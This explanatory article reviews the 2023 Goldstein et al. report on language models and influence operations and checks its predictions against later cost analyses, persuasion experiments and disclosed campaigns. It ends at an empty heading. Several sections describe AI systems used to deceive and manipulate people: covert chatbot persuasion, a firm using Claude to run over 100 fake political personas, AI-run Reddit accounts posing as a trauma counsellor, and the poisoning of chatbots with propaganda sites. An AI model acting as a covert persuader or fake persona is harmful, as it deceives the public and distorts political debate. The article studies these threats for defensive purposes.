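# Past influence operations as a guide to language-model propaganda: the 2023 report by Goldstein and colleagues and how its forecasts fared

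## What did the report take from past influence operations?

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to influence a target audience's opinions. States, political factions and hired firms run them, and between 2016 and 2022 Meta and Twitter removed well over a hundred from their platforms. A language model is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and produces new text on request. In January 2023 six researchers published a study of how language models would affect influence operations. They came from OpenAI, the company behind the GPT models, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the Stanford Internet Observatory, which investigated abuse of online platforms.

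In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues reasoned largely from precedent. They examined what had limited or exposed documented influence campaigns and asked whether a language model would have removed those problems. Their conclusions therefore depend on how accurately they interpreted those cases, and in a couple of places the record is more complicated than they describe.

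### How the authors worked

The authors circulated a white paper and then, in October 2021, held a two-day workshop with 30 specialists in disinformation, machine learning and policy, followed by months of further research. The finished report does not represent a consensus of the participants. The authors also disclosed that several of them worked directly for AI developers, which matters because companies like OpenAI largely control two of the four stages at which the report proposes to interrupt a campaign. The four stages are building the model, getting access to it, distributing its text, and forming the audience's beliefs.

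Goldstein and colleagues covered only text, because researchers had already paid more attention to fake images and video, machine-written text seemed especially hard to recognise, and access to the models was spreading quickly. They left out censorship and other forms of information control, and did not try to assess any particular government's intentions.

The report's definition of an influence operation does not depend on whether the message is true, who is behind the campaign or whether the target is foreign. A network of invented people sharing accurate articles therefore counts. In one of the report's examples, a network supporting the Tanzanian government filed false copyright complaints against the Twitter accounts of Tanzanian activists. Some campaigns aim to persuade, while others try to stir up people who already agree or to distract an audience from news that would hurt the operator.

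Goldstein and colleagues organised the possible changes using the ABC framework, which the disinformation researcher Camille François proposed in 2019. It divides a campaign into its actors (who is really behind it), their behaviour (the techniques they use, such as automated accounts or bought clicks) and their content (the stories and images they push). Investigators look at all three because any one of them can be genuine in a deceptive campaign. Real activists may use fake accounts to look more numerous, and a true article may be popular because of paid engagement.

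### What held earlier campaigns back

Goldstein and colleagues named three limits on existing campaigns. The first was resources, meaning how many writers an operator could pay, how many accounts it could obtain, and whether it could get its material in front of the right people. The second was the quality of the content. Readers tend to resist messages that contradict their established views or are poorly argued, and foreign operators often gave themselves away with a misused idiom, a recurring grammatical error, or a backtick where a native writer would type an apostrophe. The third was detectability. A campaign that platforms find and remove quickly has little time to work, and operators who expect removal may not bother to build a convincing persona (an invented identity used to post or publish).

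A language model plausibly eases all three limits, since it produces fluent, idiomatic text cheaply and can word it differently each time. But it eases the resource limit only in part, because it doesn't supply accounts or an audience, and the report's description of resources included both.

### The cases

The clearest example is copypasta, identical or nearly identical text posted by many accounts. Between 2014 and 2016, political operatives used large numbers of automated accounts (bots) to push topics into Twitter's trending lists. Writing separate posts for every bot was too much work, so the bots repeated one another, and the repetition exposed them. Twitter then reduced the influence of bots on its trending algorithm. Some well-resourced state propagandists moved to fewer, more developed personas run by people, and kept bots for liking and retweeting. Goldstein and colleagues inferred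 that a language model would let operators return to large networks without the repetition that had exposed them, so investigators would have to rely on other signals. They illustrated this by showing the most retweeted post from a Russian-backed operation in Ghana next to a machine-written post built around the same link.

The GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, published longer articles through a news site called Inside Syria Media Center, a front outlet that hid who controlled it. Some of the site's bylined journalists were invented, and the GRU tried to get their articles into publications with real readers, a technique known as narrative laundering. This partly worked. Stanford Internet Observatory's *New White Paper on GRU Online Operations Puts Spotlight on Pseudo-Think Tanks* reports that 142 web domains reposted the site's articles, sometimes within days.

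Goldstein and colleagues write that the front was exposed because its invented journalists began to plagiarise one another. An editor who had received a submission asked about the copying, got a strange answer, and started to investigate. The editors' own account, CounterPunch's *Go Ask Alice* (2017), begins earlier, with a call from a reporter who had been leaked an FBI document. The document alleged that one of the magazine's contributors, "Alice Donovan", was a fictitious identity with some link to Russia. The editors spent three weeks looking into her. They found that she had stolen an article from "Sophie Mangal" of Inside Syria Media Center, and wrote to Mangal to apologise. Mangal replied that the piece was hers and that she did not know Donovan. *Ghosts in the Propaganda Machine*, the magazine's follow-up, reposted by Transcend Media Service, adds that Mangal had been emailing the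 editors two or three times a week for a year. They had rejected everything she sent, but other sites had published much of it.

Plagiarism led the editors from Donovan to the Syrian site, and a language model writing original articles would have removed that link. But the FBI's suspicion of Donovan and the leak of that suspicion came first, and a model would not have prevented either. Mangal also had enough articles to send without one.

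The next case involves the Internet Research Agency (IRA), which was closely linked to the Russian government and had impersonated Americans on social media. By 2020 people connected with it were hiring real freelance journalists, who did not know who employed them, to write for outlets such as Peace Data. According to Goldstein and colleagues, the outlets were exposed when the freelancers began to look more closely at who was paying them. Using a language model to write the articles would remove that risk. The case fits less well with the idea that automation would bring bigger campaigns. Graphika's *IRA Again Unlucky Thirteen* counted just 13 accounts and 2 pages on Facebook, against the thousands of accounts the agency had run in 2014–2017, and described a wider trend towards fewer and more carefully made personas. Operators may have made this change only because large campaigns had become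 so easy to catch.

Influence operations have also targeted public consultations. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, and much of what it received was falsified, repeated comments. Goldstein and colleagues expected language models to make such campaigns larger and harder to spot, citing two experiments. In 2019 a Harvard medical student submitted comments written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to an Idaho consultation on its Medicaid health programme, and volunteers could not tell them from human ones. Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 state legislators, half written by the later GPT-3 and half by students. Legislators answered the GPT-3 emails slightly less often on some topics and at indistinguishable rates on others. Replies don't show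 that the emails changed any votes, but getting a reply may be enough for someone trying to fake public opinion.

Profile pictures may be the closest precedent, because propagandists had already adopted generative AI to make them. A few years earlier, anyone who wanted a photorealistic face of a nonexistent person had to run the model themselves. Then websites such as thispersondoesnotexist.com let people get one by loading a page, and generated faces became common in influence operations. Goldstein and colleagues thought it "quite possible" that without such websites, operators would have used generated faces less or not at all, and they suggested that text might follow the same pattern. They noted that in 2022 no state-of-the-art text generator was both free and easy to use. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that November, some weeks before their report appeared.

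The report also drew on several smaller precedents. In 2022 a researcher retrained a freely downloadable model on posts from the forum 4chan and used it to publish more than 30,000 messages there in three days, which suggested that one person could now do the work of many. Political actors had been hiring marketing and public relations firms to run influence campaigns. Operators had long tested material on one platform before spreading it to others. In 2016 users had manipulated Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, into producing racist posts, which hinted that propagandists might one day spread their messages through other people's chatbots.

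### What past campaigns achieved

Goldstein and colleagues were mostly cautious about whether past influence operations changed anybody's mind. Investigators usually count clicks and shares, which are poor measures of influence, and they rarely have a comparison group. But the authors offered two cases in which they thought the impact "can be clearly measured or traced".

One example that holds up well is from 2016, when the Internet Research Agency used Facebook to organise both a protest and a counter-protest outside the Islamic Da'wah Center in Houston. The agency clearly caused the event, which would not have happened without it, but bringing people onto a street doesn't show whether their opinions changed.

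The other is the Soviet AIDS rumour. In the 1980s the KGB, the Soviet security service, spread the claim that the US government had created the AIDS virus in a laboratory. Goldstein and colleagues, citing a newspaper opinion article, reported that 27% of African Americans still believed it in 2005. The figure comes from *Are HIV/AIDS Conspiracy Beliefs a Barrier to HIV Prevention Among African Americans?* (Bogart and Thorburn, 2005), a telephone survey of 500 African Americans aged 15 to 44 that examined whether such beliefs discouraged condom use. According to RAND's press release for the study, *Conspiracy Beliefs Among African Americans Deter Condom Use* (2005), nearly 27% agreed that "AIDS was produced in a government laboratory", and 53% agreed that a cure existed and was being withheld from the poor. The release does not mention the Soviet campaign. The researchers traced the distrust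 to racial discrimination in medicine, above all to the Tuskegee study, in which poor Black men in Alabama went without treatment for syphilis for 40 years so that doctors could watch the disease progress.

Historians of the KGB's AIDS disinformation campaign agree that it built on existing suspicion. In The MIT Press Reader's *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign*, the historian Douglas Selvage explains that in 1983 some gay Americans were accusing their government of making the virus, and that some African Americans came to hold similar theories. The KGB added a location (Fort Detrick, a military research site in Maryland) and spread the story abroad. American conspiracy theorists then cited texts connected with the Soviet campaign, and the KGB cited the theorists in turn. Geissler and Sprinkle (2016), in *Disinformation squared*, examined East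 German, Bulgarian and American records and concluded that many of the people who spread the story were seemingly acting on their own. The most inventive was Jakob Segal, a retired biologist in East Germany. Geissler and Sprinkle could not rule out that the KGB had influenced him, but they found no evidence of it.

The accusation still reached the CBS Evening News by 1987. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, judged the campaign likely the most successful "active measure" (the Soviet term for such operations) of the decade, according to a review of his book *Active Measures* by Leonardson (2020). But the campaign's effect on belief is the difference between the survey's 27% and the share who would have believed the statement anyway, which the survey could not measure. The statement put to respondents also left out Fort Detrick, the one detail the KGB had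 added and the only one that might have helped trace the belief to the campaign. The case is decent evidence that a state can spread an existing suspicion much further with the help of newspapers, a scientist and a television network, but weak evidence that propaganda can plant a belief.

For social media, the best evidence points to small effects or none. In a footnote, Goldstein and colleagues cited *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes and behaviours of American Twitter users*, by Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019). Bail and colleagues surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats in October 2017 and again in November, and used Twitter's records to see who had interacted with IRA accounts between the two surveys. They found no substantial effect on any of six outcomes, which included feelings towards the other party, political ideology and the range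 of political accounts people followed. The main comparison included only 44 people who had interacted with the accounts, against 1,106 who had not, so it could have missed a modest effect, though three larger versions of the analysis produced the same result. The users most likely to interact already had the most one-sided networks, which left little room for the accounts to change them. The data also came from a year after the 2016 election, and Bail and colleagues said they could draw no conclusion about the election itself.

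Another team filled that gap in the month the report came out. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, linked surveys of 1,496 Americans to the posts in their Twitter timelines during the 2016 campaign. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure to Russian accounts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. One per cent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposures, and strong Republicans saw about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the race, the average respondent's timeline held about 4 posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The study covers only Twitter, and respondents may not have read the posts in their timelines. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily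 US Presidential election odds* cites some contrary evidence from a working paper, in which users contacted by Internet Research Agency bots changed how often and in what tone they tweeted, though the working paper's authors called the finding correlational.

Eady and colleagues also found that 1% of the Russian accounts produced 89% of the Russian material that reached people's timelines, mostly because ordinary users retweeted it. The other accounts had almost no readers. In this campaign at least, generating more text would not have solved that problem.

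Such operations had a formidable reputation partly because the people running them also assessed the results. Goldstein and colleagues took from Rid's book the observation that intelligence agencies have inflated their results for bureaucratic gain. The AIDS campaign is an example. The Stasi, East Germany's security service, claimed successes that Geissler and Sprinkle found it had not achieved, and it once mistook a fiasco for a success.

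The habit continued after the Cold War. In *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024), Rid described leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor that cloned Western news sites. Its staff kept a list of 163 press reports about their own exposure and made a promotional video for the Kremlin that opened by boasting of that exposure. Lund University's *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, a study of the same contractor, likewise concluded that some Western analysts had overestimated the campaign's impact and that the agency had turned countermeasures to its advantage. This complicates the third limit described by Goldstein and colleagues, because detection may help a contractor who needs a client to keep paying, even though it hurts an operator who needs an audience to believe something. They allowed in a footnote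 that some operators want to be found, but they treated low detectability as an advantage throughout.

### The seven predictions

The authors condensed their reasoning into seven potential changes. It seems fair to treat each as a prediction in a limited sense, because it names a direction of change that later evidence can support or contradict, though it gives no date or size. Whether they count as predictions is debatable, since the authors described their projections of how the technology might develop as "not intended as explicit forecasts", and most of the seven use "may" or "could". But the authors also expressed high confidence that language models would be useful for influence operations, and their web summary is titled *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns*. The version that OpenAI published adds that propagandists would probably turn to open-source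 models if developers kept the best ones out of reach.

The report bases its prediction about discoverability on several real campaigns, but its prediction about new tactics is not based on any past operation.

| Part of the ABC framework | Predicted change | Past case behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | More propagandists, of more kinds | No past operation; the 4chan model of 2022 and the Idaho comments of 2019, each the work of one person |
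| Actors | Hired firms become more important | Marketing and public relations firms already running campaigns for political clients |
| Behaviour | Automated writing makes campaigns larger | Bot networks of 2014–2016; bulk fake comments to the Federal Communications Commission in 2017 |
| Behaviour | Existing techniques become more efficient | Testing material on one platform before spreading it to others |
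| Behaviour | New techniques appear, such as one-on-one persuasion by chatbot | No past operation; Microsoft's Tay is the nearest precedent |
| Content | Messages become more credible and persuasive | Personas betrayed by wrong idioms and slang |
| Content | Propaganda becomes harder to discover | Bots betrayed by copypasta; plagiarism at Inside Syria Media Center; the IRA's suspicious freelancers |

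## Does AI-written text make propaganda cheaper and more persuasive?

Several of the seven predictions depend on text becoming cheaper to produce, and one depends on it becoming more persuasive. Goldstein and colleagues supported the cost claim with a short calculation. There was little evidence on persuasion in January 2023, but researchers have since run experiments with more than 100,000 people.

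### The cost of a usable post

Goldstein and colleagues compared the cost of paying people to write posts with the cost of paying people to check a model's drafts. The calculation uses six quantities:

- n is the number of usable posts the operator needs.
- w is the hourly wage.
- L_h is the number of posts one person can write in an hour.
- L_r is the number of drafts one person can review in an hour.
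- p is the share of the model's drafts that are good enough to use.
- c is the cost of generating one draft, including a share of whatever the operator spent on obtaining the model.

Writing by hand takes n/L_h hours and therefore costs n·w/L_h. With a model, the operator needs n/p drafts to end up with n usable ones. Each draft costs c to generate and w/L_r to review, so the total is (n/p)(c + w/L_r). The model is cheaper when

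(1/p)(c + w/L_r) < w/L_h

If the operator uses a public model, or reuses its own model for many campaigns, c falls to roughly the price of the electricity. Setting c to zero and cancelling the wage leaves

L_r/L_h > 1/p

Using a language model is cheaper only if finding a usable draft takes a reviewer less time than writing a post. If a fifth of the drafts are usable, the reviewer has to get through more than five in the time it takes to write one post. This condition doesn't depend on the wage, so cheap labour doesn't protect human writers from replacement unless generation costs are significant.

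Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator needs 1,000 posts and pays workers $10 an hour. A worker can write 6 posts or review 60 model-written drafts in an hour, and a quarter of the drafts are usable. Writing the posts by hand costs about $1,667. Getting them from a model means reviewing 4,000 drafts, which costs about $667 plus the cost of generation. Generation would have to cost 25 cents a draft to cancel out the saving.

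The calculation covers only the writing. An operator also needs accounts that the platform doesn't remove, a way to distribute the posts, and an attentive audience. If writing were a quarter of the operator's budget, the 60% saving in this example would reduce the whole budget by only 15%.

The calculation also assumes that operators would otherwise write new text, but many copied it instead. DC Weekly, a Russian-linked site that posed as an American news outlet, copied other sites' articles until September 2023, when it started rewriting them with an OpenAI model. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, found that its daily output rose to 2.4 times the level of its busier period before the switch, though they could not rule out other causes. Leaked fragments of the site's prompts suggest that the model also helped choose which stories to rewrite, which would have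 saved labor that the formula doesn't count.

### Musser's estimates

Musser, a co-author of the report, compared the costs of human-written and AI-drafted posts in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (August 2023). Musser took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour from press reports about Russian operations. These figures imply an average cost of 44 cents per human-written post. For AI-drafted posts, Musser assumed that generating a draft cost 0.06 to 2.4 cents and that people could review drafts 2 to 10 times as fast as they could write posts, a range borrowed from studies of programmers using AI suggestions. Musser then ran the cost model on 10,000 random combinations of these values.

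On average, a language model became worthwhile in the simulations once about 25% of its drafts were usable, though 95% of cases fell between 12% and 51%. If 75% were usable, an operator would save about $3 million over 10 million tweets, or roughly two-thirds of the writing cost. In 95% of cases, the saving fell between $430,000 and $9.4 million. Musser estimated from Twitter's incomplete data releases that operators linked to Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had each posted more than 10 million tweets. But the saving is modest for a state, since the Internet Research Agency alone had an estimated budget of $10 million in 2014.

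Reviewers' wages made up most of the remaining cost, so cheaper generation would change little. An operator who posted drafts unread would save far more, since the cost per post would fall from 44 cents to at most 2.4 cents. Musser thought most operators were unlikely to do this with the models of 2023, except those who only wanted to distract people. Models have become much more reliable since, so these estimates probably understate the saving.

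Musser also examined whether developers could deter propagandists by monitoring API access, meaning use of a model through the developer's servers. Musser assumed that each time a developer caught propagandists misusing the model, one of their workers would spend between half an hour and two hours setting up a new account. If their only alternative was writing by hand, and 75% of the model's drafts were usable, the developer would need about a 4% chance of detecting misuse from each output to make the model not worth using.

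Monitoring can add only so much to an operator's costs if the operator can switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without supervision. If the monitored and open-weight models both produce usable text more than half the time, and the open-weight one does 90% as well, even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of 10 million tweets, because beyond that point the operator switches. By the same reasoning, states had little reason to build their own propaganda models. Musser estimated that training one from scratch for $4.6 million would save money over adapting an open-weight model for $600 only if the operator planned more than about 410 million posts.

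All of this assumes that propagandists try to minimise costs. Musser doubted that they always do, since a government department whose status depends on its headcount may not want to replace its writers.

### Propaganda articles

The experiments with emails to state legislators and comments to Idaho's Medicaid consultation tested whether machine-written text could pass as human, but they did not test whether it persuaded anyone.

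Josh Goldstein, the report's first author, had already run a persuasion experiment with other colleagues, which they published in 2024 as *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues). It tested GPT-3, so it is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers took six articles from covert campaigns that probably came from Russia or Iran and had GPT-3 write three articles on each of the same topics. In December 2021 they asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with each article's main claim, for example that Western sanctions had caused a shortage of medical supplies in Syria.

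| What respondents had read | Share agreeing with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article on the topic | 24.4% |
| GPT-3 articles, unselected | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, without the two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from edited prompts | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| Edited prompts, best of three articles on each topic | 52.7% |

The last figure overstates GPT-3's persuasiveness because it uses the articles that respondents had found most convincing, which an operator could identify only by testing them first. The increases over the control group are also likely to be larger than propaganda would achieve on familiar subjects, because many respondents probably had no firm opinion about Syrian medical supplies. But this applies equally to the human-written articles, so the comparison between them and GPT-3's articles is sound. Only 2 of the 18 unedited articles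 failed to make the intended claim, which puts even GPT-3 far above Musser's break-even point for this task.

Wack and colleagues repeated the test with propaganda that an operator had published. They showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine that DC Weekly had posted before or after it adopted AI. Both sets raised agreement with the articles' claims, the older ones slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods. For articles, then, the evidence better supports the view that AI makes propaganda of about the same quality cheaper than the prediction that it makes messages more persuasive.

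### Conversations

Goldstein and colleagues also thought that propagandists might use chatbots to persuade people one at a time. The evidence for this idea has become much stronger. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in Science in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after talking, and on average a persuasive conversation moved them 9.4 points relative to a control group. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message, and over a third of its effect remained a month later.

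Goldstein and colleagues suggested that propagandists might soon use demographic information to write closely tailored articles, but were unsure whether this would be worthwhile. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalising the conversations, using details such as age, party and the participant's own explanation of their views. Personalising increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. This effect is much smaller than worries about microtargeting would suggest, possibly because a chatbot already responds to what a person tells it. Personalising may still be worthwhile for an operator who already has the data, because a model can tailor text at almost no extra cost.

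Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Further training after that stage could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also used a second model to choose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An operator without access to the best commercial models could therefore still get a fairly persuasive chatbot.

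The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which produced a 10.6-point change, compared with 8.3 points for simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. The same instruction also made the models less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under others. The models were more persuasive because they made more claims. The false claims do not seem to have caused the increase, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more convincing.

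Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, later gave the same instruction to other models and found that it made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT models considerably less so. Across 19,145 participants, they also found that chatbots were more persuasive than campaign adverts. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower college fees, chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points and a short video by 13.5. But the chatbots' arguments were longer, with a median of 614 words, while a video lasted a minute or less.

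Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, made a fairer comparison by having both sides hold text conversations. The whole project included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems beat ordinary people by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for them. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to a human length and pace, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Its advantage seems to come mostly from fitting more claims into a conversation. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims.

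Many influence operations want people to act, as the Internet Research Agency did when it organised rival protests in Houston. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could get people to act, using 14,779 participants in the UK. Talking with an AI increased the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. This resembles campaigns that try to mobilise existing supporters, although signing a petition takes much less commitment than joining a protest.

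Opinions about well-known candidates appear harder to move. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a *Nature* study in which about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

### From a paid survey to a social media feed

Unlike people scrolling through a feed, the participants in these experiments had agreed to read or talk about politics, usually for money. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Most experiments measure only acceptance, because the researchers make sure that participants receive the message.

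As an illustration, suppose a conversation moves people by 10 points, but only one in a hundred of the people an operator approaches will have it. The average effect on everyone approached is then 0.1 points. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues more generally that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. An operator would therefore usually gain more from reaching a larger audience than from writing better text.

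There is some evidence that people will stay in a political conversation once it starts. In the 2025 study in Science, participants could collect their full fee after two exchanges, but they continued for seven on average. But they had signed up for a study, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubted that many people would sustain such conversations elsewhere.

A feed also contains competing messages, which far outnumbered the Russian posts on Twitter in 2016. Experiments usually show people only one side and measure the effect immediately. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An operator who wanted a lasting change would probably have to reach the same people repeatedly.

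Participants in the Nature study of the presidential race knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which may have reduced its effect. A covert operator would not disclose that intent. Knowing only that the writer is a machine may not matter much, since Chen and colleagues found no difference between chatbots that claimed to be human and chatbots that admitted to being AI. A warning about persuasion may matter more. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), warning participants before the conversation reduced the effect by roughly 46% across two experiments with final samples of 1,992 and 1,216 people.

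Chen and colleagues also tried to include the cost of finding an audience. They estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 by ordinary campaigning, but that ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand. The models they used predate the improvement that Chen, Kalla and Le found, so a chatbot's cost per voter may be lower now. The estimate also applies to a campaign that can advertise openly, whereas a covert operator has to find its audience through accounts that platforms are trying to remove.

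## How have propagandists used language models since 2023?

Goldstein and colleagues thought that propagandists with no machine-learning skills might start relying on language models once an easy-to-use text generator became public. ChatGPT was already public when their report appeared, and DC Weekly began using an OpenAI model within the year.

Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI, which had exposed 30 covert influence operations by October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI can read its users' requests, including internal memos that an outside investigator would rarely see, but it can't see what operators do with other companies' models or with open-weight models on their own computers. That gap may be large, since OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates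 in the US* (2026) notes that China's strategy for "cyber special operations" emphasises locally run Chinese models.

The same report described a Chinese campaign that blamed American data centres for rising electricity bills. In The Executive Brief's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts stoked US data-centre backlash over electricity prices*, Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, doubted that China would use OpenAI's models if it were serious about influencing that debate. If Linvill is right, the known cases over-represent careless or half-hearted operators. OpenAI has a stake in the debate because it depends on data centres, but it found no sign that the campaign had shifted opinion.

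### Newcomers and hired firms

Goldstein and colleagues expected cheaper text to attract more propagandists and more kinds of them. But most of the operators identified so far were already running influence operations. Rybar, which used ChatGPT in a campaign aimed at Africa, is one of the largest information networks working in the Kremlin's interests, according to Kabachynskyi in *Russia Runs ChatGPT-Powered Propaganda Farms to Target Africa*. In October 2026, OpenAI exposed a Russian campaign in Latin America that it named "Dark Clark". Evidence suggested that the campaign was connected to a successor of the influence network associated with the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

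The clearest newcomer is The Wire by Acutus, an American site described in Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*. (A super PAC is a US political fundraising committee.) The site published 94 articles from late December onwards. An automated pipeline drafted and reviewed the stories, and an AI detection tool classed 69% of them as entirely machine-generated. A news site that needs hardly any journalists is the kind of entrant Goldstein and colleagues had in mind, but this one had political money behind it and may not have needed cheap text to get started. The prediction has weak support so far, though it may yet turn out to be right, since small new operators are probably the hardest for investigators to notice.

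Hired firms are much easier to find. STOIC ran one of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on covert campaigns, in May 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds actors from Russia, China, Iran, and Israel attempting to use* identifies STOIC as a commercial company in Israel. KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel* reports that it used AI to write and edit articles and comments for Instagram, Facebook and X, and to invent personas with biographies. The people behind the data-centre campaign probably worked on the social media team of a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients.

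In August 2025, Vanderbilt University's Institute of National Security publicised internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company with ties to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The documents describe a system for producing tailored propaganda through AI personas. The company had also collected profiles of 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy disputed the researchers' account. The documents are better evidence of what the company wanted to build than of what it achieved, and propaganda contractors have reasons to exaggerate.

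Firms therefore play a large part, as Goldstein and colleagues expected, but such firms were already spreading in 2022. The researchers thought firms would become more important because automated writing would win them business they would otherwise lose, and none of these cases shows that this happened.

### Comments, code and reports to the boss

The prediction that existing techniques would become more efficient has the best support of the seven. In the data-centre campaign, the operators asked ChatGPT for short comments in the voices of ordinary Americans and comic strips about electricity prices, based on a real regional newspaper's reporting. They also asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms, and used the model to extract usernames and format data for spreadsheets. The operators of a second Chinese campaign, which criticised US tariffs, requested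 colloquial comments in bulk, with character limits. They asked for text in English, Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan.

Goldstein and colleagues gave an example of a technique that might become cheaper: testing material on one platform before spreading it to others. The data-centre operators used ChatGPT to polish a report about Facebook that proposed a similar approach, with repeated tests of topics, formats and audiences alongside paid advertising. This shows that the model helped write the plan, but not that it made the testing cheaper.

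AI can also help an operator fake a response to its own posts. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it disrupted at least 10 malicious AI campaigns* (2025) describes a campaign that OpenAI called "Sneer Review", in which a Chinese network posted critical comments about a Taiwanese board game whose theme includes resistance to the Chinese Communist Party. The network then generated an article about the supposed backlash.

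Dark Clark's operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. Bot Mutiny reports that in most cases OpenAI did not see them using the chatbot to create campaign material. The operators also claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with, as intelligence agencies and contractors had done before.

On the prediction about scale, there is good evidence that automation lets an operator publish more, but much weaker evidence that it brings a larger audience. DC Weekly published far more after it adopted AI, and Wack and colleagues found that it also covered a wider range of subjects. But Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told NPR in 2024 that AI boosted volume and improved translation without solving the main problem, distribution. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) likewise reported no significant increase in audience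 due to its services.

### New techniques

The new technique that Goldstein and colleagues described most fully was using chatbots to persuade people one at a time. Experiments have since shown that this can work, but there seems to be no well-documented case of a propagandist doing it covertly on a large scale. The closest example is an unauthorised experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich, which became public in April 2025. Over several months, their AI-run accounts posted more than 1,700 comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some accounts used invented identities, such as a trauma counsellor, and some replies drew on guesses about the other person's age, sex and politics. Since a few academics could do this, a propagandist presumably could too.

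Automated networks of accounts are better documented. In April 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, described a firm that had used the model to run more than 100 political personas on Facebook and X for several clients. The firm used Claude to write comments and to determine when each account should like, share, reply to or ignore a post. A human team would once have made those decisions, so the model did more than lower the cost of writing. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but nothing they posted went viral.

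The Wire by Acutus also used bots to email real people under fake bylines and ask for quotes, which could give a machine-written article genuine sources. The data-centre operators posed as Chinese immigrants and drafted messages urging a YouTuber to have a former Chinese police officer talk about American failures. OpenAI described this tactic as apparently novel, though a human writer could have used it at any time.

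Some propagandists may also be trying to influence chatbots by filling the web with material for them to find. The 2023 report anticipated this, citing Tay and research on "poisoning" language models. The main suspected case is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian content in many languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested four chatbots and found much lower rates, with 5% of answers repeating false claims and 8% referring to the network's sites. Those references appeared mostly in answers to obscure questions with few reliable sources. There is still little evidence that the network was built to influence chatbots or that it often does so.

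New techniques have appeared. The best example is software that manages a network of accounts, but Goldstein and colleagues had put more weight on chatbots that persuade people in private.

### Two fronts that kept the old shortcuts

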